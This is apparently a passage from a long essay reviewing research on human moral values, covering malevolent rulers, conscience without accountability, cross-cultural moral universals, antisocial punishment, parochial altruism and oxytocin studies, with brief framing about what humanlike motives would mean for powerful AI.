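Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that a few exceptionally cruel leaders have done a disproportionate share of the harm in history. They define malevolent people as those with very high levels of psychopathy, sadism, narcissism or Machiavellianism (habitually manipulating others for personal gain). Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister and not a very reliable witness, said Hitler had the film of his would-be assassins' executions shown repeatedly.

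If 3.5% of rulers were malevolent and each did 50 times as much harm as an ordinary ruler, they would cause about 64% of the total harm (1.75 ÷ 2.715). Nobody knows the real multiple. Althaus and Baumann also point out that people who are reluctant to murder or betray their rivals are at a considerable disadvantage where there is no rule of law. Callous people may therefore have the greatest advantage where rulers' power has the fewest limits.

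The argument that leaders' personalities explain the harm they did has several weaknesses. Biographers look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and may overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Power may have made the harmful leaders worse, and political instability and extreme ideologies may explain more than personality does. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm, which is good evidence against explaining everything by ideology. But Khrushchev had helped to carry out Stalin's purges in the 1930s. His later restraint suggests that who led the country mattered a great deal, and also that someone who could govern fairly mildly had been willing to take part in mass murder under a different leader.

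### Conscience without witnesses

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether people who aren't malevolent would stay decent if nobody could ever hold them to account. He wants to know whether humanlike motives would keep an AI kind to people if it were far more powerful than they are.

The pessimistic argument starts from Byrnes's account of his own honesty. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This deters him only because he can conceive of getting caught. Someone clever and powerful enough to rule that out would never have the thought, and nothing else would hold them back. On this view, the desire for approval reliably produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another.

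The optimist replies that people also want to look good to Jesus, or even a cartoon character, who can't catch them in the ordinary way. Byrnes also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he's right. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is mainly protecting his pride in being honest and correct, which he can also hurt in private. People who only feared getting caught would be dangerous, because they would wait for a plan that couldn't fail.

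The pessimist concedes that pride may work for a while, but thinks it needs occasional real experiences of approval and shame to last. Flattery makes this worry more serious, because a ruler's courtiers praise him whatever he does, and their approval stops giving him any reason to prefer kindness to cruelty. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but that this is "not automatic".

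In Bendahan's experiment, leaders were anonymous and their followers couldn't retaliate, yet 19% of those who gained power never broke the standard they had endorsed. This seems to support the optimist's view of some people and the pessimist's view of many others. If Zhu and colleagues are right that power makes people more generous mainly when others can see them, that also supports the pessimist's view.

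### Restrained rulers

The optimist's historical example is Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore for 31 years, who in Byrnes's words "stayed pretty sane and humble". Lee didn't plunder the country, and he stepped down in 1990. But his government held opponents without trial, including Chia Thye Poh for about 23 years. Lee had to win elections and keep foreign investors happy, so he was never free of checks, as the optimist admits.

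Althaus and Baumann list Lee among several autocrats who governed relatively well. Another is Juan Carlos I of Spain, who inherited Franco's powers in 1975 and helped turn the country into a democracy. Prosecutors later investigated his hidden foreign wealth and dropped the case in 2022, partly because he had been immune from prosecution as king. He gave up power when he could have kept it, but seems to have behaved worse with money, where he had legal immunity.

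Gorbachev is better evidence for the optimistic view. In 1989 he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall although he had the troops to save them. Some of his colleagues would have preferred a harder line, and in 1991 a group of them tried to overthrow him, so fear of his colleagues doesn't explain his restraint. Fear can also make rulers crueller. Stalin could never be certain his generals wouldn't depose him, and in the late 1930s he had many of them shot. Because a dictator like him still has people to fear, it is hard to tell how much of his cruelty came from the lack of checks on his power.

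The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, also on Althaus and Baumann's list, comes closest to showing the kind of pride the optimist describes. No court or election could remove him, yet in notes apparently written only for himself, he warned himself not to turn into a Caesar. He still owned slaves and fought long wars of conquest and defence on the Danube. He also left the empire to his son Commodus, who had grown up at the same court and whom ancient historians remembered mainly for his cruelty.

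## What moral values societies share and where they differ

Marcus Aurelius tried hard to be a good man by the standards of second-century Rome, which allowed him to own slaves. In other times and places, people with much the same reward circuitry have grown up with very different standards. The more these standards differ, the less inborn rewards alone can explain what people value. Values that all societies share might still come from those rewards, but they might also come from problems that every group has to solve.

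### Seven values in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to predict that people everywhere would consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

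The evidence came from 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in a large archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of how particular peoples live. The paragraphs covered a sample of 60 societies spread across the world. Coders read each paragraph and decided whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. For example, one ethnographer wrote that the Amhara of Ethiopia consider it shameful to neglect obligations to relatives, which is evidence that they approve of helping family.

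The coders found 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance, although seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described people there as valuing respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% |
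| Helping family | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 72% |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 9 | 15% |

The near-perfect agreement is weaker evidence of shared values than it looks, because coders counted any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Ethnographers are unlikely to use such phrases about people who despise their relatives or steal freely.

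The data also had many gaps, with the coders finding a judgement in only 264 of 420 possible cases (63%) across 60 societies and seven behaviours. Curry and colleagues reasonably blame thin ethnographies for most of the gaps, since they found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs of text. But gaps also make disagreement easier to miss. Even if a fifth of all societies disapproved of dividing things fairly, nine societies picked at random would all approve about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The evidence on property, from 54 societies, is much stronger. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment in 15 cultures, warns that databases coded from ethnographies often have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

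### Counting moral words

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the test to another 196 societies. They drew up a dictionary for each value, with words such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and calculated what share of each paragraph's words came from each dictionary. They then used the hand-coded paragraphs to work out how well these shares predicted a human coder's decision. Across all 256 societies, the proportion in which the resulting model detected a given value ranged from 47% for fairness to 90% for group loyalty.

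Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are too high. In the 2,436 paragraphs they used to check the model, human coders had found family values in 138. The model found them in 579, and 469 of those were false alarms. It classified 80% of the paragraphs correctly, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 94%. The more useful result is that moral words were about as common in the 196 new societies as in the original 60, so the values themselves probably are too.

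Counting words also can't distinguish approval from disapproval. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent exceptions to the theory. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting, and their heroes were healers. Some Pashtuns in Pakistan encouraged their children to steal and saw a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance.

Alfano and colleagues think that in such cases one of the seven values has outweighed another, as when bravery outweighs respect for property. That may be true of the thieves, but this explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any harmful act that people admire involves some courage, loyalty or skill.

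### Cooperation with whom?

TVOL (2018), an online magazine about evolution, published a much bolder version of the conclusion, that everyone agrees it is right to promote the common good. The ethnographies mostly show people approving of cooperation within their own group, which can do great harm to outsiders. The coders' instructions listed going to war to defend one's group as a way of helping it, and defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues mention that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own other people. A society that kept slaves and punished anyone who stole them would therefore count as respecting property.

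The German policemen who massacred Jews at Józefów in 1942 acted in line with several of the seven values, including deference to superiors and loyalty to comrades.

The list has no general rule against hurting people. Paul Bloom, one of the psychologists behind the 2007 study of infants, objected to this in a comment published with the paper, saying he suspects that punching a stranger in the face would get someone in trouble anywhere in the world. Curry and colleagues replied that people condemn harm when it undermines cooperation, approve of it as punishment or self-defence, and see some harm between competing groups as morally neutral. If they are right, the values that all societies share give outsiders little protection.

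*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that adults tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it.

Agreement about cooperation within groups is also weak evidence about inborn rewards, since groups that admired theft and betrayal among their own members would not have lasted. Rules about sex, food and the dead vary more, and the theory covers them less fully. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust.

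### Fairness in small-scale societies

Economic games can reveal differences that a list of shared values does not show. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported how people in 15 small-scale societies played the ultimatum game, a version of the dictator game in which the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% of the money on average, and the second player almost always accepted. In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village, the average offer was 58%. Machiguenga families work mostly on their own, while Lamalera's crews hunt together and divide each whale by elaborate rules.

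Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, looked for factors associated with such differences. They measured each population's involvement in markets by how much of its food it bought rather than grew, gathered or hunted. People in populations that bought more of their food made fairer offers. Followers of a world religion such as Christianity or Islam also made fairer offers on some measures, and people in larger communities were more willing to punish unfairness.

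Markets may lead people to treat strangers fairly, but people who already do so may also find it easier to trade. Historical societies near trade routes tended to have moralities that distinguished less between insiders and outsiders, which is some evidence that markets have an effect of their own.

People do not always welcome generosity. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich et al.) reports on games played by 1,762 adults in 15 populations. In several populations, some people were willing to punish overly generous offers. This makes sense where gifts create debts. In parts of New Guinea, someone who accepts a large gift may have to repay it at an inconvenient time or accept a lower rank than the giver.

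### Punishing generous people

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that some city dwellers also punish generosity. They had 1,120 university students in 16 cities play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decided how many to contribute. In one version, players could also pay one token to take three from another group member. The table shows average contributions in eight of the cities.

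| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. With punishment, contributions nearly doubled in Boston and hardly changed in Muscat. Students in Boston mostly punished people who had contributed less than they themselves had, while students in Muscat and Athens often punished people who had contributed as much or more. Across the 16 cities, people contributed less where this antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation of −0.90).

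Revenge seems to be one of the main motives for punishing generous players. Players never learned who had punished them, but they could guess it was one of the more generous ones, and those who had just been punished were more likely to punish generous players in the next round. Other players may have resented people who made them look selfish.

In de Quervain's brain-imaging study, punishing a cheater activated part of the striatum. If taking revenge on a generous player is rewarding in the same way, similar reward circuitry could sustain cooperation in Boston but undermine it in Muscat.

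Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and where more people thought tax evasion or fare dodging could be justified. The economist Herbert Gintis suggested a link with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit. Its students seldom punished generosity, although the country scores poorly on political freedom. Students in one city may not be typical of their country, and with only 16 cities it is hard to tell which national difference matters.

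### Accidents

Societies may also disagree about what makes someone blameworthy. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. In one story a man took someone else's bag, either on purpose or because he mistook it for his own. Other stories involved hitting someone, poisoning a village well and breaking a food taboo. People rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

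Overall, a bad intention or motive made the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale about 5 times as high. The odds were 20 times as high for theft, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. They had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa, a Fijian island. Barrett and colleagues note that people in parts of the Pacific consider it improper to speculate about other people's reasons.

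The anthropologist Dan Sperber disputes the Yasawan result in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. The islanders gave almost the same mild ratings to everything, including poisoning a well, so he thinks they may have assumed that the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. He also doubts that "bad person" or "punishment" means the same thing everywhere. Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation could come from people interpreting the stories differently. The results are better evidence of differences in how societies answer such questions than of Yasawans ignoring intentions in daily life.

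### Revenge and infanticide

Some moral differences between societies are too large to be explained by the questionnaire used. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 168 societies on whether a victim's relatives may take revenge on the offender's relatives. People considered it legitimate in 90 of the societies, including 38 where it was a moral duty, and illegitimate in the other 78.

The study of 60 societies could easily miss this disagreement, because its coders counted avenging a relative's death as a way of helping family. A society that required men to take revenge and one that hanged them for it would both count as valuing family, if an ethnographer had recorded people in the second society praising loving mothers.

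Societies have disagreed sharply about infanticide. Greek and Roman parents often abandoned unwanted newborns, many of whom died, while Jews and early Christians condemned the practice. Roman law made killing an infant a capital crime in 374 AD.

### One morality or many?

Some of these disagreements could come from a single morality applied to different circumstances. Parents in a starving band who can feed only one of two babies may let the other die, and still love their children as much as anyone does. But hardship doesn't explain why rich Romans also abandoned newborns. When Rome outlawed killing infants in 374, it was no richer than it had been two centuries earlier, but its emperors were now Christian.

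Herrmann's experiment is a better test because every student faced the same rules. If societies differed only in their circumstances, the students should have behaved alike. A defender of that view could reply that the students brought different expectations, since it makes sense for someone who expects generosity to provoke revenge to contribute less.

Expectations matter less in a study of parking tickets by the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel. Until late 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York could ignore parking fines without penalty, and those from more corrupt countries ran up far more unpaid tickets. All the diplomats had the same immunity in the same streets, so the difference must have come from habits or norms they brought from home. Violations almost stopped once the city could take away diplomatic number plates, so circumstances also had a strong effect.

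Curry and colleagues favour another interpretation, which is that societies share values but rank them differently. It seemed to them that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. A simple formula shows how much this could explain:

approval = w₁ × (good done to family) + w₂ × (good done to group)

A modest shift in priorities can change whether an act is considered right or wrong. Suppose avenging a brother scores +1 for family and −1 for the group, because it starts a feud. If the weights are 0.6 for family and 0.4 for the group, approval is +0.2 and revenge is considered right. If the weights are swapped, approval is −0.2 and revenge is considered wrong.

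This interpretation relies on weights that nobody measured. The coders recorded only whether a value was present, and anyone who chooses weights after learning what a society does can explain almost any custom. Priorities also vary within a culture. In another comment on the paper, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should put righteousness before his father. And weights on the seven values don't determine who belongs to the group or whether an accident deserves blame.

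Beren Millidge thinks that people get most of their values from culture, especially from language. In his account, a child's brain learns to predict what people will say, and in doing so it stores ideas close together if people often mention them together. A boy who keeps hearing about revenge alongside honour and loyalty will come to associate them. If praise has already made loyalty feel good, some of that feeling spreads to revenge, even if he has never seen anyone avenged. If he instead hears about revenge alongside murder and prison, revenge will come to feel bad to him.

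In Millidge's account, inborn rewards largely control behaviour when people are hungry or in danger, but they leave comfortable people with a lot of freedom, and culture shapes how people use it. Millidge calls this proposal speculative. It also requires a reason for children to care about what is considered good in their culture, and Byrnes's approval reward could provide one.

Cultural learning explains more of the variation in moral values than circumstances alone, but less of what societies share. The same seven values keep turning up, which would be odd if culture could teach people to value anything. Inborn rewards or the need to cooperate may limit what a culture can teach for long. Millidge's account is also compatible with societies weighting these values differently, since culture may set the weights.

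To separate the effects of teaching from those of circumstances, researchers would need to compare neighbours who live in similar conditions but grow up with different moral ideas. Henrich's finding that religion is linked with fairness comes close to such a comparison, because religions spread largely by teaching and markets alone did not explain the link. But teaching may not fully explain it either, because people also choose their religion, and congregations provide company and help as well as sermons.

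### Good at learning, whatever the lesson

Children could be very good at absorbing local norms under any of these interpretations, and Pope and Belrose are probably right that most people adopt their culture's values. But a process that reliably transmits local norms may not reliably produce any particular set of values.

The survey of revenge shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that 90% of children everywhere grow up to accept the local view of whether relatives may take revenge, and that the 168 societies are equally large. Judged by whether people absorb the norms of their culture, the failure rate is 10%. Now suppose that success means rejecting such revenge. The share of people who succeed is:

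0.9 × (78 ÷ 168) + 0.1 × (90 ÷ 168) ≈ 47%

The failure rate is therefore about 53%. If children learned local norms perfectly, it would rise to 54%, because the few who now reject their society's approval of revenge would accept it. The failure rate today is probably much lower, because the survey counts societies, many of them small, and most people now live under governments that prosecute revenge killings.

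## Favouring one's own group: parochial altruism

Parochial altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group, joined with indifference or hostility to outsiders. A man who avenges his brother by killing the murderer's cousin risks his life for his family and harms someone who did nothing to him. Soldiers often do the same for people they have never met. Parochial altruism differs from kin favouritism because most members of a tribe or nation are not close relatives, and from reciprocity because the helper doesn't expect anything in return. It also differs from hostility alone, since a mugger who picks on foreigners gives up nothing for his own group.

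If kindness to insiders and cruelty to outsiders come from the same source, rewards that produce more of one may also produce more of the other. Byrnes's proposed circuit is one such source, since it makes another person's pain rewarding once that person counts as an enemy. Some evolutionary theorists go further and argue that kindness and hostility could only have evolved together.

### How war could spread altruism

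Charles Darwin suggested that war favoured tribes whose members helped each other. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, turned this idea into a computer simulation. In the simulation, one gene makes people altruistic or not and another makes them parochial or tolerant, which gives four types of people.

| | Tolerant | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
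| Altruist | Pays to help the group and gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Pays to help the group, gains nothing from other groups and risks death in war |
| Non-altruist | Pays nothing and gains from peaceful contact | Pays nothing, gains nothing from other groups and doesn't fight |

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults, and people who earn more have more children. Each altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. The altruist gets back less than 0.001 and so loses about 0.009 overall. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, for a total of up to 0.026. Parochial people don't get this gain. Tolerant non-altruists therefore do best within every group, and without war the other types would become rare.

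In each generation, every group meets another. If T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups, the chance of a hostile meeting is:

P(hostile) = 1 − T₁ × T₂

When 85% of each group is tolerant, the chance that a meeting is hostile is about 28%. A hostile meeting leads to war only if one side has a clear advantage in fighters, and only parochial altruists fight. If they make up 60% of one group and 30% of the other, the chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference, 30%. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, 75% of the weaker group's survivors die too (2.5 × 0.3), and the winners' children take their places. Otherwise the war is a draw and nobody else dies.

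Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. Tolerant altruists don't fight, and because the simulation keeps group sizes fixed in peacetime, their generosity doesn't help their group grow. Parochial non-altruists provoke other groups but won't risk their lives, so they lose the benefits of peace without conquering anyone. A group with many people who have both traits can win wars and replace its neighbours.

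Each fighter would still have more children by switching to another type, even though the switch would make defeat more likely. Fighters survive as a type because evenly matched groups avoid war. Most wars are against groups with fewer fighters, so the children who settle the conquered land are disproportionately the children of fighters.

The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists and about 15% were parochial. In the warlike state, both figures were about 85%, and roughly two-thirds of people were parochial altruists. A population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Parochial altruists were rarer when groups were larger or migration was higher, because groups then differed less from one another.

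### Was there enough war?

The simulation depends on frequent war among early humans. In its warlike state, 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for real foragers, based on archaeology and ethnography, that is more than three times as high. Even if that estimate is far too high, there could still have been enough war for the theory to work.

Some anthropologists doubt that it is even roughly right. Many of the foragers ethnographers studied lived near farmers or colonists, whose presence may have made them more or less violent than their ancestors. Signs of fighting between groups are rare in skeletons more than about 13,000 years old, although few that old survive. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that lone individuals committed more than half of them. Most of the killings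 came from personal quarrels, family disputes, executions within the group or accidents. But nearly half of the 148 took place in a single society, so the overall figures are weak evidence about foragers in general.

Choi and Bowles's assumption about what happens after a defeat is more questionable than the death rate. They describe most early conflict as intermittent, with occasional casualties, yet in their simulation the winners can kill most of a neighbouring group and settle its land. Small raids over a generation might have the same effect, but only if the winners then settled the land.

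*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the theory implausible. A cultural version, in which people learn to be loyal and hostile during conflicts, remains open. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that teaching can redirect or override parochialism, and that they have no evidence that the two genes in their simulation exist. The simulation shows only that selection could have favoured a combination of loyalty and hostility.

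### Protecting one's own

In *Beware of the Others?* (2006), Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr tested for parochial altruism among members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea that were not hostile to each other. One player, the divider, had 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decided how much to give a recipient. An observer had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them on punishing the divider, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. The researchers varied which of the three players came from the same group.

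Observers punished stingy dividers whatever groups the players came from, but they punished much more when the recipient came from their own group. They were harshest when an outsider had been stingy to a member of their group, and a little more lenient when the divider belonged to it too. Dividers expected this leniency and gave less when the observer came from their group. They gave more when the recipient came from their group.

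This pattern could make ordinary injustice between groups hard to stop. If the police and most of the thieves in a town come from one group and the victims come from another, the thieves can expect lenient treatment. But the observers in Papua New Guinea also gave up some of their own money to punish people who had been unfair to outsiders. The theory that cooperation evolved because groups wiped each other out doesn't obviously predict that. Choi and Bowles think a mixture of types could explain it, with tolerant altruists protecting everyone and parochial altruists protecting only their own group. This is possible, but a mixture could fit many other results too.

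### Compatriots and foreigners

In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled 212 experiments on cooperation within and between groups. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. A gap of this size means there is about a 59% chance that someone paired with a member of their own group will cooperate more than someone paired with an outsider. The chance would be 50% if group membership made no difference.

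The largest test of favouritism towards compatriots is *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021). Its 18,411 participants each made 12 decisions about how much of 10 units, worth about 25 minutes of average pay, to give a partner, who would receive double the amount given. Some partners were compatriots, some were foreigners and some had no stated nationality. Participants favoured compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them.

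The favouritism was widespread but small. Participants gave about 4.1 units on average, and only about 0.3 units more to compatriots than to other partners. Average giving varied much more between countries, from 34% of the units in Japan to 49% in Bolivia. The typical Bolivian therefore almost certainly gave more to foreigners than the typical Japanese participant gave to compatriots.

Most participants played for imaginary money, but some in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money and showed just as much favouritism. The amount of favouritism was not related to a country's rule of law, religiosity or quality of government. In Henrich's games in small-scale societies, by contrast, fairness to strangers was linked to markets and religion. Romano and colleagues note that studies of less industrialised societies have found larger differences in favouritism, and their own online samples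 would have missed the people in those studies.

### Groups chosen by a coin

People have many reasons to favour compatriots, including a shared language and what they learned at school. In the 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel tried to remove all such reasons by sorting people into groups by trivial criteria, such as how many dots they thought they had seen. He intended these "minimal groups" as a neutral baseline, to which he would add other features until favouritism appeared. But people in the minimal groups already gave more to members of their own group.

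Young children sometimes do this too. In *Consequences of "Minimal" Group Affiliations in Children*, Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) gave 33 children, mostly five-year-olds, a red or blue T-shirt depending on which of an experimenter's closed hands they chose. The children then rated photographs of unfamiliar children on a six-point scale, giving those in their own colour an average of 4.3 and those in the other colour 3.8. When they shared out coins, 58% favoured their own colour and 21% favoured the other.

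In a second experiment, Dunham and colleagues put 43 children in coloured shirts but never called them a "group". This time 51% gave more coins to their own colour and 40% gave more to the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hearing an adult name the groups may therefore matter as much as belonging to one.

In a much larger study, *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race children* (Straka, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), 716 American children aged four to six also showed a small bias, preferring their own randomly assigned group by 0.22 standard deviations. The bias was clear among white children but not among black children, though the difference between them could be due to chance. Children with a stronger bias towards their assigned group were no more likely to prefer their own race, so racial preferences at this age may have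 other causes.

Children favour their own group less consistently when they share than when they say whom they like. *The influence of cooperation and competition on preschoolers' prosociality* reports that preschoolers shared equally with both groups, although they knew who belonged to which. Yang and Dunham, in *Minimal but meaningful*, found that older children, aged five to eight, still favoured their own group when sharing, even after the experimenters stressed that the groups were arbitrary. In *The sense of belonging reduces ingroup favoritism in children*, six-year-olds favoured their group if it had excluded them or not interacted with them, but shared equally if it had clearly included them. Some of the favouritism may therefore be an attempt to be accepted, driven by the desire for approval.

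Children also learn early what groups expect of their members. Steimer (2026) reports a study in which two-year-olds expected people to put group loyalty ahead of their own preferences when outsiders were present. Children who know what loyalty requires may not be loyal themselves, but this knowledge would make a group's norms easier to absorb.

### Love of insiders or hatred of outsiders?

People who favour their own group may dislike outsiders, or they may simply like insiders more. A formula that Böhm and colleagues use helps to separate the two:

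value = own money + α × (insider's money) + γ × (outsider's money)

The weight α is how much a person cares about someone in their own group, and γ is how much they care about an outsider. Favouritism requires only that γ be lower than α. If α is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, for example, the person would rather give £10 to an insider than to an outsider, but would also give up nearly £2 to get the outsider £10. Hatred requires γ to be negative. If γ were −0.2, the person would pay nearly £2 to destroy £10 of the outsider's money.

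The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that much discrimination comes from preferring insiders and involves no hatred. For example, an employer who hires only the children of friends may wish everyone else well. This still harms the people who never get an interview, but Brewer's argument suggests that most people would not go out of their way to hurt outsiders.

In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv used a game between two groups to test whether people are motivated more by helping insiders or by harming outsiders. Players could keep their money, put it in a pool that helped their own group, or put it in a pool that gave their group the same help and also took money from the other group. Almost all contributions went to the harmless pool. Letting group members talk beforehand increased contributions to that pool, but not to the harmful one. The studies pooled by Balliet's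 team also suggest that love of insiders is the motive. So do the decisions Romano and colleagues studied in 42 countries, although they warn that their game was not well suited to detecting a wish to do harm.

These results are reassuring only when people can help their own side without harming the other. When they can't, love of their own group can cause much of the damage that hatred would. In one of Böhm's experiments, 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 played a game that had only the harmful pool. People who cared more about fellow supporters paid more into it. War often presents the same choice, because a soldier may be able to protect his comrades only by killing people on the other side.

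Böhm and colleagues also measured how people divided money between an insider and an outsider when their own earnings weren't at stake. They took 2,156 measurements from 1,121 people in five studies. In 43% of the measurements, people were generous and treated insiders and outsiders about equally. In 14%, they were generous but favoured insiders without trying to hurt outsiders. In another 29%, they showed the same mild favouritism but mostly kept their own money when they could. Parochial people who weren't altruists were therefore about twice as common as parochial altruists. The four most common combinations of preferences, none of which included a wish to leave outsiders worse off, made up 94% of the measurements, so at most 6% could have come from people with that wish.

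One of the five studies involved the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighbouring groups and often have relatives who were killed or injured. When 111 Nyangatom divided money between one of their own people and a member of a hostile group, 100 showed the mild kind of favouritism. Those who lived near the border, where fighting was more common, were more generous to other Nyangatom than those who lived further away, but no more parochial. The result fits only half of Choi and Bowles's prediction that conflict increases both traits. Dividing an experimenter's money is also a poor test of what someone would do in a raid.

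If selection had joined generosity to insiders with hostility to outsiders, the same people might be expected to show both. In Böhm's German and American samples, more generous people were also fairer to outsiders (correlations of 0.43 to 0.62), and among the Nyangatom the two were unrelated. Choi and Bowles could reply that their simulation links the traits across groups and periods, not necessarily within each person. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* describes the wider evidence as mixed on whether the traits occur together.

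### Expecting something back

Toshio Yamagishi thought that people help members of their own group because they expect other members to help them in return, not because they love insiders. In Tajfel's experiments, each participant's payment depended on what others gave. When Yamagishi and his colleagues fixed everyone's payment in advance in a 1993 experiment, the favouritism disappeared.

The pooled experiments partly support him. The gap between insiders and outsiders was 0.42 standard deviations in games where players depended on each other, but only 0.19 in situations where they didn't, such as the dictator game. It was also larger when both players knew they belonged to the same group. In *Anticipation of future cooperation eliminates minimal ingroup bias in children and adults* (Misch, Paulus and Dunham, 2021), favouritism disappeared when participants expected to cooperate later, which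 suggests expectations matter more than the group label.

But there is still a gap of 0.19, and concern for reputation doesn't seem to explain it. Romano and colleagues, including Yamagishi, told participants that some of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym and that others would stay private. People gave slightly more in public, but they favoured compatriots just as much in private. They also expected compatriots to give more, which fits Yamagishi's theory better. Yet participants made each decision with a different partner and got no feedback, so a selfish participant had no reason to give anything. If people gave more to compatriots because they expected more from them, they may have been matching others out of habit rather than for profit, as some players of the public goods game may do even with computers.

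### Oxytocin

De Dreu and his colleagues reported in 2010 that the hormone oxytocin promotes parochial altruism. Men given an oxytocin nasal spray contributed more to their own group in Halevy's game than men given a placebo, but no more to the pool that also harmed the other group. In further experiments, men given oxytocin were quicker to act against outsiders in defence of their group, but no quicker to attack without provocation. Newspapers had been calling oxytocin the "love hormone", but these results suggested that it mostly promotes goodwill towards one's own group.

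Researchers have since found reasons to doubt the wider research on oxytocin sprays. A 2005 experiment found that a spray made people more trusting, but when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated it in 2020 with 677 participants, they found no overall effect on trust. It is also unclear how much of the hormone gets from the nose to the brain.

Most of the studies were too small to be reliable. In 2016, Hasse Walum, Irwin Waldman and Larry Young estimated that a typical study of healthy people had about a 16% chance of detecting a real effect of the usual size. Suppose researchers test 100 possible effects, of which 25 are real. They would detect about four of the real ones and, at the usual 5% significance threshold, get false positives for nearly four of the other 75. About half of their positive results would be false, and journals that prefer positive results would leave out many of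 the negative ones. De Dreu's finding may still be true, but it needs a large replication before it can support any claim about inborn rewards.

Research on wild animals avoids the doubts about oxytocin sprays. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that the chimpanzees' own oxytocin system is involved when a group acts together against its neighbours. This is consistent with an old biological basis for group loyalty, although a hormone that rises during a conflict may result from cooperation rather than cause it.

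### A fault or the intended design?

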